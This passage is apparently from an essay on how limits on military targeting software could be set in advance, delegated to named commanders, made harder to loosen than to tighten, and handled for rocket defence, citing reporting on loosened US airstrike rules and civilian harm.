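But as Gersten tells it, this failure was the reason for the cut-off values. Central Command wanted numbers agreed in advance so that a commander in the field could act without such an argument. Gersten still thought a number couldn't account for the confusion of war, but his story suggests that limits set beforehand can save time, because people need to ask only about the exceptions. A table that already allowed a brigade to deliver fuel or a company to receive warnings would save time in the same way.

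A force can also let a named commander change the limits. American rules of engagement already work this way. According to Just Security, they include "supplemental measures", such as permission to use certain weapons, which senior headquarters can keep for themselves or delegate. Before an expected attack, a corps commander might let one brigade's software recommend targets from unchecked drone video for twelve hours, along a single road with no civilians on it. The order could take a minute to give and would leave a record.

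Making limits easy to change also makes them easy to loosen. The delegation to MacFarland came with a higher tolerance for civilian deaths. In 2025 the Trump administration let senior officers strike designated terrorist groups without White House approval, according to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025). An official told CBS News that this could weaken such groups faster but raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, told Defense Daily there was strong evidence that lower cut-off values led to better outcomes for civilians.

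It should therefore be harder to loosen a limit than to tighten one. Any commander could tighten a limit for his own troops, but only the named commander could loosen it. The looser limit would lapse unless he renewed it. Even he should not be able to loosen some limits, such as the ban on identifying phone owners.

Rocket defence doesn't leave time for even a one-minute order. A force would have to give radar data its own row and permit automatic firing at incoming rockets when no friendly aircraft were nearby. Somebody would also have to keep the positions of friendly aircraft up to date in the software.
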